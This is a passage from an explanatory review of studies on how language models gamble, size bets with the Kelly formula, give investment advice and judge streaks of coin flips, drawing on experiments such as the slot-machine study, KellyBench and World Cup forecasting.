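| Only whether to play, at $70 a round | 2% | $68 | 18% | 1.0 |
| The bet, once, up to $70 | 5% | $37 | 45% | 1.9 |
| The bet in every round, up to $70 | 85% | $31 | 100% | 15.9 |
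| The bet in every round, up to $100 | 80% | $31 | 100% | 15.1 |

Letting the model pick its stake once or raising the maximum stake made little difference to how often it went bankrupt. The bankruptcy rate jumped when the model could change its stake between rounds. Lee and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from choosing a stake after a loss, which is when loss chasing happens.

The freedom to bet less after a loss may matter as much as the freedom to bet more. With a fixed stake of $70, one loss leaves $30. If LLaMA plays on, the program stakes all of it, with a 70% chance of ruin, and LLaMA usually stopped instead. When it could switch to a smaller bet, it always played on, and many smaller bets ruined it far more often than a few large ones. Being unable to afford the same bet again can't be the whole explanation, though. A model that had picked the average one-time bet of $37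 could have paid for a second round, yet LLaMA went on less than half the time under the one-time-bet rule.

The effect also depends on the prompt. The comparison at equal maximums used the prompt with all five additions. With the basic prompt, two of the three models never went bankrupt at any maximum, whether or not they chose their bets.

### Playing on when the odds are known

The basic prompt gives neither the payout nor the chance of winning, so a model might play because it doesn't know that players lose money on average. That explains only some of the bankruptcies. In the four models that Lee and colleagues checked, prompts that stated both figures led to at least as many bankruptcies as the other prompts. But those prompts also tended to contain more additions in total, and the bankruptcy rate when models chose their bets rose from 11.5% with no additions to 59% with all five. Among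 prompts with the same number of additions, those that stated both figures had bankruptcy rates 5 to 8 percentage points lower. Knowing the odds may not be the reason, since a prompt with three additions that states both figures can include only one other, such as the instruction to set a target.

In a more direct test, the models were told that the game has a negative expected value and that stopping at once maximises expected value. When they could vary their bets up to $70, this cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's bankruptcies from 32% to 2% of games and Gemma-2-9B's from 15% to none. Without the instruction, these two models may not have calculated the expected value, or may not have been trying to maximise it. The instruction addresses both problems, so the experiment can't distinguish between them. LLaMA-3.1-8B's bankruptcies also fell, from 82% to 47%, but if it was trying to maximise its average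 payoff, it often failed to do so even after being told how.

### Goals that move

Lee and colleagues studied the effect of goals in a second task. In each round, the model could leave with its money or invest in one of three gambles. In the version for LLaMA and Gemma, the gambles paid 1.8 times the stake with a 50% chance, 3.6 times with a 25% chance, or 9 times with a 10% chance. All three lose 10% of the stake on average, so they differ only in how much their outcomes vary.

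Across the six models, about 19% of investment games ended in bankruptcy when the prompt had no instruction to set a goal, and about 36% did when it had one. An instruction to maximise the reward made no difference. With a goal, the models also picked the riskiest gamble in 38–42% of choices, up from 26–32%. The four closed models account for most of the increase in bankruptcy. GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 16% to 50%, while Gemma-2-9B's stayed at 11%. LLaMA-3.1-8B, which did worst at the slot machine, went bankrupt in only 11% of the investment games with a goal. Letting the models choose their bet size also mattered less than it did at the slot machine, and mostly made the games longer. A model's results in one game are therefore a poor guide to its results in another, even when both games lose 10% on average.

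Taking more risk to reach a target can be sensible. Suppose a player has $100 at the slot machine and cares only about getting to $300. Betting everything at once succeeds 30% of the time, while a series of $10 bets succeeds only about 8% of the time, because the player bets more money in total and loses an average of 10% of it. This player should stop at $300, but the models often raised their targets. Counting only goals that the model stated outright, they did so in 25–37% of the games with the goal instruction, and at least some of these increases came after the model had reached its earlier target. If a model raises its target after a success and keeps playing toward it after a loss, the target gives it no point at which to stop. In one printed answer, GPT-4o-mini has doubled its money to $200 and now aims for at least $500 as a buffer. In another, Claude-3.5-Haiku is down to $66 and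 plays on because it wants to reach $100.

### What the models' internal activity adds

For the two open models, Lee and colleagues could also examine the numbers a model computes as it processes the prompt. They removed whatever the balance and the round number could explain, then tried to predict the model's bets from the remaining activity. This explained 7–27% of the variation in betting aggression, depending on the model and the game. A rule fitted to one game did not work in another, so this is not yet a general way to detect risky betting.

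To test whether the activity causes the bets or only predicts them, the researchers took the average activity in rounds where the model bet boldly for its situation and subtracted the average from cautious rounds. Adding this difference to the activity while the model played raised its bets. Removing it lowered Gemma's average bet from 6.6% to 2.8% of its balance, and LLaMA's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Because the researchers calculated the difference from the bets themselves, the result shows that they can raise or lower bets, but not why the model bets. The effect only partly carried over to other games. On Gemma, seven of ten planned tests came out as predicted, and the pass mark set in advance was eight.

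The pattern that predicted the bets had no such effect when the researchers added it, and they conclude that the pattern that reveals the risk is different from the one that sets the stake. This conclusion may depend on their method, because they fitted the predictive pattern to features that a separate tool extracts from the model's activity. When they fitted it to the raw activity instead, adding it did raise the bets, although they did not compare this version with random patterns.

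In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) studied a human tendency to take more risk after an open loss, such as a fall in the price of shares one still holds, and less after a settled one. They described such outcomes to 25 models and asked each for its next bet. Taken together, the models bet more after a large open loss than after breaking even, but less after a small one. After settled losses, they bet more when the loss was larger, whereas people become more cautious. So the models do react to losses, but not in the human pattern of loss chasing. In the small model Gemma 3 4B, Walsh and Barkett also found a pattern of activity that usually distinguished settled outcomes from open ones. Adding this pattern to the model's activity did not reliably change its bets, and the median change was zero at every strength they tried. They intervened at only one layer of one model,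 so a different intervention might have worked.

### Is it addiction?

Lee and colleagues ask in their title whether models can develop a gambling addiction, but they use "addiction-like" only to describe a pattern of behaviour and do not claim that a model feels craving or withdrawal. They justify the term with clinical criteria for pathological gambling, such as chasing losses and losing control over bet size. The word "develop" is harder to defend because it suggests that gambling changes the gambler, whereas playing does not alter the model and each game starts from scratch.

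Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, reviewed 43 studies that apply psychiatric terms to machines or induce comparable states in them. They consider the slot-machine experiment closer in design to animal experiments than any other research on emotion and mental disorder in language models. But they object that half of the prompts hinted at a hidden pattern, and so described the belief the researchers were looking for. Lee and colleagues partly address this in the final version of the slot-machine paper. When they left out the prompts with the hint, talk of patterns was more common with chosen bets in four models and less common in two. The hint also raised the bankruptcy rate less than the instructions to set a target or maximise the reward did, so it is unlikely to be the main cause.

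A more serious problem is that the models' training text describes how gamblers behave. A record of lost bets followed by a request for the next one resembles the start of a gambling story, and a model can continue it without any process like addiction. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other developers to predict what a person would do in the same situation. If they predict the result correctly, it could come from either an addiction-like process or a continuation of familiar text. None of the 43 studies included this test. Lee and colleagues tested a narrower kind of imitation by putting an example game in the prompt, in which the player either bet cautiously or raised the stakes. Among the closed models, only Gemini-2.5-Flash clearly followed the example, and only when it could choose its bets. It went bankrupt in 21% of games after the cautious example and 52% after the one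 with rising stakes. This test doesn't rule out imitation of the training text, because all of the models had already been trained on it before they were given either example.

On this evidence, "loss chasing" fairly describes some of the models' behavior, as long as the term refers only to their bets. "Addiction" implies a lasting condition that nobody has shown the models to have.

### Playing a rich or a poor character

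Imitation is easier to see when the prompt assigns the model a character. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models*, Dubedy (2026) had GPT-4.1 play three slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor character. Each machine paid double the stake on a win. The first won half the time and the second 35% of the time. The third started at 40% and became more likely to pay out with each consecutive loss. The model was not given these odds. A session could last up to 50 rounds.

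The rich character's sessions lasted 1.1 rounds on average, including the decision to stop, and it placed only 16 bets in 150 sessions. The middle-income character lasted 7.8 rounds and the poor one 37.4. The poor character's bets averaged $6.74, the smallest in dollars but 13.5% of its starting balance, compared with 4.5% for the middle-income character. It seems almost never to have stopped by choice, so its shorter sessions probably ended because the money ran out. It didn't raise its bets much after losses and, like LLaMA, lost everything by continuing to play.

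Dubedy uses prospect theory to explain the result, arguing that the poor character takes risks because it is already in the domain of losses. A simpler explanation is that the model followed its instructions. The rich character's instructions were to preserve its wealth and avoid unnecessary risk, while the poor character's were to take calculated risks to improve its situation. Following these instructions would have produced the same ranking. The characters also started with very different sums ($10,000, $500 and $50), so the experiment can't show what poverty alone does to the model's choices.

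GPT-4.1 also seemed to learn little from the results. In every round it rated the risk from 0 to 100, and the poor character's ratings hardly changed over a session. Dubedy takes this as a failure to update beliefs. That conclusion is a little too strong, because the figure combines all three machines, and a good learner's ratings should have gone up on the bad machine and down on the fair one. However, the model's separate ratings of fairness averaged 60 for the fair machine and 54 for the one that won only 35% of the time, so it did not learn to tell them apart very well. (Whether models misread streaks of wins and losses is a separate question.)

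### Would newer models do the same?

All six models in the main experiment are small or inexpensive and date from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4.1 is also from 2025. Lee and colleagues leave larger models to future work, and nobody seems to have repeated their experiment on the leading models of 2026. Those models may well do better, because recent models mostly choose by expected value when the odds are stated, which at this slot machine means not playing. Even GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini never went bankrupt in the test of the expected-value instruction, whether or not they received it.

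Newer models can still lose everything in harder settings. In *KellyBench* (2026), where models bet on a season of matches, Gemini 3.1 Pro went bankrupt in three of its five runs. But the models had to forecast the results themselves, so a bankruptcy may come from a bad forecast as well as a reckless stake.

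## Can models size bets and investments so that they survive?

Knowing the right stake helps distinguish a reckless bet from a bad forecast. The right stake on the losing slot machine was zero. When the odds favour the player, the right stake is less obvious, because betting too much can ruin someone even in a game that pays on average.

### The Kelly stake

A bet at even odds either doubles the stake or loses it. If the chance of winning is 55%, each dollar staked earns 10 cents on average, so a player who wanted the highest expected value would bet everything every time. Ten such bets turn $100 into $259 on average, but only because the player has a 0.25% chance of ending with $102,400, and otherwise ends with nothing. The reasoning models did well at one-off gambles by choosing the option with the higher expected value, but that rule is ruinous when the player stakes the same money again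 on each new bet.

Suppose the player instead bets a fixed share f of current wealth each time. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. If p is the probability of winning, then over many bets about a fraction p of them win. Taking logarithms turns the product of all these multiplications into a sum, and the average growth per bet is:

g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

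Growth is highest where the slope of this curve is zero:

p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f) = 0, which gives f = 2p − 1

With p = 0.55, the best stake is 10% of wealth. For a bet that earns b dollars of profit per dollar staked, the same steps give the general Kelly stake:

f* = [bp − (1 − p)] / b

If the result is zero or negative, the player should not bet. The table shows what different stakes do to $100 over 100 bets at even odds with a 55% chance of winning.

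| Share of wealth staked | Typical growth per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets | Average wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | $146 | $165 |
| 10% | 0.50% | $165 | $270 |
| 20% | −0.01% | $99 | $724 |
| 40% | −4.4% | $1.13 | $5,050 |

Each of these bets has a positive expected value, and average wealth rises with the stake. But at the higher stakes, most of that average comes from a few very lucky players. At a 40% stake, one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, so a player needs about three wins for every two losses to break even.

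Maximising growth in this way is the same as maximising expected utility when utility is the logarithm of wealth. Someone who bets the Kelly stake therefore has a particular, fairly bold attitude to risk. Over a long series of small bets, they have roughly an even chance of falling to half the starting sum at some point. Betting half the Kelly stake reduces that chance to roughly one in eight and keeps about three quarters of the growth.

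A second reason to bet less is that real bettors have to estimate p. A player who thinks the 55% chance is 60% will calculate a Kelly stake of 20%, and their money will stop growing. One who thinks it is 70% will stake 40% and lose nearly everything. Underestimating the chance is safer, since a player who puts it at 50% doesn't bet. Estimates that lead to bets also tend to be too high, because people bet when their estimate exceeds the chance implied by the odds, and overestimating makes that more likely. Professional gamblers therefore usually bet a fraction of the Kelly stake, such as a half or a quarter.

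### A season of football bets

*KellyBench*, which the company General Reasoning published in April 2026, replays the 2023–24 season of the Premier League, English football's top division. On each of 120 matchdays, the model receives the fixtures and the bookmakers' odds, places its bets and is then given the results. It can write and run programs to analyse decades of earlier matches. Its task is to grow its money as much as possible over the long term. Five models each played the season five times.

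| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Bankrupt runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 of 5 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 of 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 of 5 |

Every model lost money on average, and only three of the 25 runs made a profit. Luck contributed a good deal to the most profitable run, in which GPT-5.4 staked a flat 8% of its money on each bet. It more than doubled its money, lost ten bets in a row and then recovered with a single bet that paid ten times its stake.

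Nearly every model discussed the Kelly stake in its reasoning, but many did not use it when they bet. In nine runs the model used neither Kelly nor any other principled rule, and in seven it wrote code for Kelly stakes but never ran it when it bet. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for a quarter of the Kelly stake, but it kept garbling the commands it needed to run its programs. One malformed command bet 98% of its money on a match between Burnley and Luton. It had been ahead until then, but the run ended in bankruptcy.

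In one run, GLM-5 wrote three critiques of its own play that correctly blamed its losses on its assumption of a fixed 25% chance of a draw and an exaggerated home advantage, but it corrected neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro's code in one run calculated stakes from a fixed £200 instead of the money it had, and this happened to be its only profitable run.

These are mostly failures of execution, in the sense used earlier. Kimi's last bet was nearly the largest possible, but it isn't evidence of Kimi's risk attitude, because the model never chose it.

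### Bad forecasts or bad stakes?

The game was also hard to win. The bookmakers' margin was about 5.3%, so a £1 bet on an event with a true probability of 50% would return about £1.90, including the stake, instead of £2. Someone with no information beyond the odds loses on average about 5% of everything they bet. Even a player with a 55% chance of winning should stake only 5% of their wealth at these odds, half as much as at even odds. Their wealth then grows by just 0.11% per bet.

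A player with no advantage over the bookmaker should stake nothing. The rules required at least one bet per matchday but allowed bets of a penny. A model that bet a penny on each of the 120 matchdays would have lost at most £1.20 of its £220, about half a percent, and would have done better than every model's average. One GPT-5.4 run came close to this strategy, betting pennies on 60% of the matchdays after finding that its forecasts were slightly worse than the market's. So the difficulty of the market doesn't excuse the losses, since the models could have kept their bets to a penny. However, the models' task was to grow their money, which penny bets would not have achieved.

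The researchers compared the models' forecasts with the market's using log loss, which penalises a forecaster more heavily the lower the probability it gave to what actually happened. On the bets they placed, all five models did worse than the market. The difference was 0.016 for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, 0.054 for GLM-5, 0.068 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.080 for Kimi K2.5. Log loss also has a direct connection to money. If the odds include no margin and a bettor spreads all their wealth over the outcomes in proportion to their own probabilities, then:

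expected growth = market's expected log loss − bettor's expected log loss

A bettor whose forecasts are worse than the market's will therefore tend to lose even without a margin. Better staking could have slowed the models' losses but probably would not have turned them into profits.

In the opening match of one Claude Opus 4.6 run, the model's program gave Burnley, a newly promoted team, a 40.1% chance of beating the champions, Manchester City. The odds implied a chance of at most 12.5%. A winning bet on Burnley would earn £7 per £1 staked, so the full Kelly stake was (7 × 0.401 − 0.599) / 7, or about 32% of the model's money. The program bet a quarter of that, £17, and added two smaller bets on the same match. All three bets lost, costing £28 in total. The program used the right formula and staked a prudent fraction, but it should not have bet on Burnley at all if the market's estimate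 was anywhere near correct.

Claude Opus 4.6 then blended its forecasts with the bookmakers' odds, and it finished the season close to break-even. Bill Benter, a professional gambler who bet on horse races in Hong Kong, had used the same method. Blending works because the odds contain information that the bettor lacks, and because it shrinks the imaginary advantages that produce large Kelly stakes.

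Teaching models good practice may also help. The researchers had worked with professional betting experts to write a 52-point checklist for grading the models' strategies. When they gave this checklist to Claude Opus 4.6, its average loss over three runs was 0.7%, although it didn't follow all of the advice. Giving the model more than 30 research papers on football forecasting did not help.

Two people also tried the task, each with a week to prepare. One, who had two years' experience of building football models, made 5.1% on 39 bets. By that person's own probabilities, the strategy had a 38% chance of losing money, so one profitable season is weak evidence of an advantage. The other, a deep-learning researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. Both did better than any model's average, but each made only one attempt at one season, so it is hard to say how far ahead of the models people are.

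### Newer models at the World Cup

The Premier League season had ended before the models' training did, so they might have memorized the results. In its reasoning about the match above, GPT-5.4 recalled the actual score and then decided to follow its program anyway. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) avoided this problem by testing models on upcoming matches. About a day before each of the tournament's 104 matches, four agents searched the web, gave probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, and bet up to $100 of play money.

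The table includes each agent's Brier score, which is the sum of the squared differences between its probabilities and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and the betting market scored 0.4688.

| Agent | Brier score | Bets | Average stake | Bets against the market favourite | Return on money staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.4705 | 73 | $21 | 58% | −18.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4729 | 55 | $27 | 36% | +8.0% |
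| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4828 | 103 | $84 | 14% | +3.7% |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 0.4706 | 104 | $61 | 5% | +10.3% |

None of the agents forecast better than the market. They all agreed on the most likely result in 92% of the matches, so the large differences in their returns came mainly from which odds they accepted and how much they staked.

Ding and colleagues describe Grok's staking as Kelly-like because it bet more when it was more confident (a correlation of 0.85). But the Kelly stake depends on the bettor's advantage over the odds. A Kelly bettor would stake nothing on a team with an 80% chance of winning if the odds already imply that chance. Grok's stakes correlated only weakly with its estimated advantage (0.13), and since its probabilities closely followed the market's, a Kelly bettor with the same forecasts would have skipped most of the bets.

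Its profit probably reflects how the tournament went. Favourites won more often than the odds implied, and betting $100 on the favourite in every match would also have made 10%. Likewise, Claude Opus 4.8's loss is not clear evidence of bad judgement, because the model looked for underpriced underdogs in a month when underdogs did badly. But its habit of staking more on less likely outcomes is hard to reconcile with Kelly, which usually calls for small stakes on long shots.

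This experiment can't show whether the newer models would avoid ruin, because they started each match with a fresh $100. In *KellyBench*, by contrast, a model that lost its money early had nothing left to bet.

### Taking the stake out of the model's hands

One response to these failures is to let the model forecast and have ordinary software decide the stake. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, built a system of this kind called Raven-Agent. It trades on Polymarket, a prediction market where people buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs q dollars and the model believes it will pay out with probability p, the Kelly formula becomes:

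f* = (p − q) / (1 − q)

For a contract that costs 40 cents and has a 55% chance of paying out, the Kelly stake is 0.15 / 0.60, or 25% of wealth. Raven-Agent bets a quarter of the Kelly stake, about 6% of wealth here, because the 55% is only an estimate. The software enforces limits that the model cannot override. It caps each trade and the total amount at risk, limits related bets on the same event, sells positions that have lost too much, and stops opening new ones after a large fall in the account's value.

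To separate staking from forecasting, Wang and colleagues took forecasts that the system had already made and replayed them under five rules.

| Rule | Trades | Total staked | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 whenever the forecast exceeds the price | 58 | $580 | −10.7% |
| Same trades, stake proportional to the claimed advantage | 58 | $580 | −55.5% |
| $10 if the claimed advantage exceeds 5 percentage points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% |
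| $10 on trades that pass Raven-Agent's filters | 42 | $420 | −4.7% |
| Quarter Kelly on trades that pass the filters | 42 | $820 | +15.9% |

The second row illustrates the danger of sizing bets from estimated probabilities. The claimed advantages were largest where the forecasts were most wrong, so betting in proportion to those advantages multiplied the losses fivefold.

The profit in the last row is less convincing. On these yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25. Raven-Agent's forecasts scored 0.329, which is worse, and the ones that passed the filters scored 0.258, still worse than 0.25. The last two rows contain the same 42 trades, so the difference between them comes only from the size of the stakes, and a few large bets that happened to win could account for it. Wang and colleagues call the results preliminary.

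*Prediction Arena*, an earlier experiment summarised in the same paper, gives better support for fixed limits. Six leading models each traded $10,000 on the exchange Kalshi for 57 days, with no separate system to choose their stakes. All six lost between 16% and 31% of their money. The models often ignored the risk guidance in their prompts, but they could not exceed the limits built into the software, such as a maximum of 15% of their money in any one market.

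Limits cannot give a model an advantage it lacks, and neither can accuracy alone. Wang and colleagues also describe an agent whose training made it more accurate at predicting the market but worse at making money. This can happen when an agent pays too much for bets it is likely to win. If a contract has an 85% chance of paying $1 and costs 90 cents, buying it loses more than 5% on average.

### When the advice depends on a picture

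In ordinary investing, models more often give advice than trade on their own account. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested whether such advice follows from the model's beliefs. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, chose repeatedly between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either paid $10 or lost $10. The stock was either good, with a 75% chance of the gain, or bad, with a 25% chance. The model was not told which kind it had, but was shown the stock's result after every choice.

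A good stock is worth $5 on average and a bad one −$5. If the model thinks the stock is good with probability π, its expected value is 10π − 5 dollars, which exceeds the bond's $3 only if π is above 80%. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts at 50% should move to 75% after one gain and to 90% after two. A risk-neutral investor would therefore buy the bond after one gain and the stock after two.

Before each choice, the models saw a picture, such as a marriage proposal or a losing sports team, and described the memories it brought to mind. The instructions said that the pictures had nothing to do with the investment, yet the models chose the stock about 17 percentage points more often after positive pictures than after negative ones. Their stated probabilities stayed close to the Bayesian answer and barely changed with the picture. They would have earned significantly more by acting on those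 probabilities.

Risk aversion could explain why a model buys the bond at 85%, but no stable risk attitude explains why a photograph of a basketball player changes its choice. The error appears to arise when the model turns its belief into a choice. But in the main experiment, the model stated its probability only after it had chosen and seen the stock's latest result. When Zheng asked for the probability directly after showing the picture, the picture shifted the stated probability too. So irrelevant material may affect the models' beliefs more than the main result suggests, and the effect may fade once new evidence arrives.

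The effect was smaller in the GPT-5 models, which fits the general finding that newer models follow expected value more closely. Text can also shift a model's choices. Zheng trained copies of GPT-4o-mini on invented restaurant reviews, and the copy trained on positive reviews chose the stock 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the copy trained on negative ones. With invented financial news, the figures were 59% and 34%. An investor could easily introduce similar text by complaining about a bad week before asking what to buy. If many investors use the same assistant and text from a shared source influences its answers, their mistakes will tend to be in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

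### What risk suits a client?

An adviser whose choices always followed from its beliefs could still recommend the wrong amount of risk. The right amount depends on what the client's money is for, when they will need it, how large a loss they could absorb, and how much uncertainty they are willing to live with. A client's willingness to take risks may not match their capacity to absorb losses, since a nervous heir may be able to afford large losses that a bold retiree living on savings cannot.

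Risk-neutral advice ignores both a person's willingness to take risks and their capacity to bear losses. *Artificial Finance* (Erdem and Ashok, 2025) posed 14 questions from a survey of people in 53 countries to seven models from that period, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1. On the lottery questions, the models mostly answered with the expected value. In one case their median answer was $6,000, while the median over all the countries and models was $100. Expected value is easy to defend as a guide for small, separate gambles, but it is a poor guide for someone's life savings, as it was for the player who staked everything at even odds.

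The models also discounted future money inconsistently, which matters for saving. Their median answers treated $100 today as equal to $105 in a year, which implies an annual discount rate of 5%, and to $259 in ten years, which implies 10%. An adviser using the 5% rate would value a pension payment due in ten years about 60% higher than an adviser using the 10% rate.

Judging whether a client could have endured an investment also requires the drawdown, the fall from the highest value so far, which final returns don't show. The best run in *KellyBench*, in which GPT-5.4 gained 34%, ended about 40% below its peak. One GLM-5 run finished with a loss of 30% but had fallen by two thirds from its peak. These final returns don't reflect the experience of a client who had invested at the peak or started to count on the gains.

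*Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026) had Gemma 3 27B divide a budget among nine investments for each of 324 invented investors, who differed in their tolerance for risk, time horizon, goals, access to banks and exposure to inflation. On average, the model put 22% into cryptocurrencies and related tokens, including 8.5% into Bitcoin. In 8% of the portfolios, Bitcoin made up more than a fifth. That much Bitcoin might suit a young investor who wants to speculate, but it would be alarming for someone who needs the money next year, and an average over all the investors doesn't distinguish between them.

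Wu then strengthened a pattern of internal activity that responds to text about Bitcoin. The average Bitcoin share rose to 13.7%, and it rose for 182 of the 324 investors, although nothing about them had changed. Weakening the pattern lowered the average to 3.9%. Users can't normally change a model's internal activity, but they choose how to word their questions. When Wu asked nine models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3, to rank eight assets, Bitcoin's average rank was 5.0 as reliable money and 1.5 for use in a crisis with capital controls. Some of that shift is reasonable, because an asset that is hard to block is more useful in such a crisis. It would be worrying only if the wording changed but the client's situation didn't.

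A tester could check whether a model's investment advice suits the client by keeping the available investments the same and changing one fact about the client at a time. If retirement moves from thirty years away to next year, the share in risky assets should normally fall. That share should not change if the only difference is a cheerful photograph at the start of the conversation.

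## Do models think that past outcomes change the odds?

The Kelly formula uses the chance of winning to set the stake, so a player who wrongly thinks that a run of losses has changed that chance will bet the wrong amount even if they apply the formula correctly. Two events are independent if knowing the outcome of one does not change the probability of the other. Flips of a coin known to be fair are independent, so after five heads in a row the chance of another head is still 50%. Outcomes were not independent on one of the slot machines in Dubedy's experiment, where each loss raised the chance of a win.

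Someone who commits the gambler's fallacy thinks that tails is "due" after five heads from a fair coin. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (He, 2018) cites evidence of this fallacy among lottery players and immigration judges. Someone with the hot-hand belief expects a streak to continue, which is an error when the outcomes are known to be independent with fixed odds.

The two beliefs lead to opposite predictions, but they can have the same source. *CogBias* (2026), which measures such biases in language models, credits the economist Matthew Rabin with showing this. Someone who expects even a small sample to look like the whole population will expect tails after a few heads from a coin they know to be fair. If they don't know the odds, a long streak of heads looks too unlikely for a fair coin, and they conclude too quickly that the coin favours heads. In Kevin He's model, managers interview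 job candidates one after another. After one poor candidate they expect a good one, and after several poor ones they decide that this vacancy attracted an unusually weak pool.

### When a streak should change the forecast

Suppose a coin is fair with a probability of 90%, and otherwise lands heads 80% of the time. Before any flips, the chance of heads is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 53%. Five heads in a row have a probability of 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031 with the fair coin and 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.328 with the biased one. By Bayes' rule:

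P(biased | five heads) = (0.1 × 0.328) / (0.1 × 0.328 + 0.9 × 0.031) ≈ 0.54

P(heads next) ≈ 0.54 × 0.8 + 0.46 × 0.5 ≈ 0.66

After ten heads it would be about 78%. The flips of either coin are still independent, but the streak is evidence about which coin this is. To test a model for the hot-hand error, the prompt therefore has to give the odds and state that they are fixed. Otherwise the model may just be learning the odds from past outcomes, as it must when it is shown past payoffs instead of stated odds.

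Researchers have looked for these errors in the probabilities models give for the next outcome, in the sequences they write when asked to be random, and in their bets after a streak. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### The probability of the next flip

*CogBias* cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT models committed the gambler's fallacy when predicting sequences. Models improved quickly after that. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 ten questions about beliefs, including one on the gambler's fallacy. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten correctly, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two right. But psychologists have used these questions for decades, so a model may recognise them and recall the answers.

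Coin flips generated for the experiment avoid that problem. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, gave small open models texts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on" and measured the probability that each model assigned to "heads" as the next word. With no earlier flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Models without instruction training gave heads a probability of roughly 60–80%, even when the prompt stated a different figure. Once the prompt listed actual flips, the models' probabilities moved towards what those flips implied.

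To see how much weight the models gave to older flips, Gupta and colleagues kept a running count of heads (α) and tails (β), and shrank both by a factor γ at every flip:

α ← γα + 1 if heads, otherwise γα

β ← γβ + 1 if tails, otherwise γβ

P(heads next) = α / (α + β)

With γ = 1, this is ordinary Bayesian learning. The best fits ran from 0.31 for Gemma-2-2B-Instruct to 0.91 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 0.47. Taken literally, Llama's value means that five heads in a row would move its estimate from 50%, after a long record, to about 99%. An ordinary Bayesian who began with no idea of the coin's bias and had seen 25 heads and 25 tails would go to only 54%. So these models lean towards expecting streaks to continue, the opposite of the gambler's fallacy. It is less clear that this is a mistake, because the researchers fitted γ to sequences in which the coin changed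 from 75% heads to 25% heads halfway through, and discounting old flips is sensible when the coin changes.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, kept the coin the same for 100 flips. They told seven open models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, that its bias was unknown, and asked for a prediction after each flip. Their Bayesian reference treats every bias as equally likely at the start:

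P(heads next) = (1 + heads so far) / (2 + flips so far)

After five heads in five flips, this gives 6/7, or 86%. The smaller models mostly stayed too close to 50%, and the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The average error of Qwen 3B, one of the smallest models, was 26 percentage points when each flip came in a separate message, but only 15 when the flips came ten at a time.

Samanta and colleagues read the extreme probabilities as overconfidence, but the prompt may explain them instead. It asked the model to predict the next flip and to answer only A or B. The way to be right as often as possible is to name the more likely side every time, so if a coin lands heads 75% of the time, a model that puts almost all its probability on the letter for heads may be answering the question well. The small models' caution is also defensible over the first few flips, since most real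 coins are close to fair, but not after a hundred flips.

A prompt that describes the coin as fair would be the best test for the gambler's fallacy, because any movement away from 50% would then be an error. *BayesBench* has such a prompt, but its main experiments used a coin of unknown bias. For newer models, the closest evidence is Zheng's investment experiment, in which GPT models up to GPT-5.4 gave probabilities close to the Bayesian answer after runs of gains and losses. This shows that they can learn from a streak, but it doesn't show whether they ignore one when they should.

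### Sequences that are meant to be random

People asked to write down random coin flips switch between heads and tails too often and avoid long runs. Early chat models did the same. Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, collected 200 sequences of 50 flips from each model at each of 13 stated probabilities of tails. The longest runs in GPT-3.5's sequences were clearly shorter than chance would produce. A simple rule reproduced part of this behaviour. If p is the stated probability of tails:

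P(tails next) = 2p − share of tails in the last five flips

The rule expresses the gambler's fallacy as a formula and cuts off results below 0 or above 1 at those limits. If p is 50% and four of the last five flips were tails, it gives tails a chance of only 20%. At a stated 50%, the GPT models mostly alternated between heads and tails, so the main comparison used 51%.

Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked several models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, to flip 20 coins. In eight flips, a fair coin switches sides 3.5 times on average, or at half of the opportunities. Most of the models averaged around five switches, or about 70% of the opportunities, even at high temperatures. People switch about 60% of the time. Llama 3 began 97% of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads.

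Frequent switching between heads and tails does not show that the models believed heads must be followed by tails. When Llama 3 wrote its flips without spaces or commas between them, its switching rate fell from 65% to 38%, below the 50% of a fair coin, and a belief about coins should not depend on punctuation. *FLIPS* (2026) also cites contrary evidence about the early models, a 2024 comparison by Harrison in which ChatGPT-3.5 produced random numbers better than people did.

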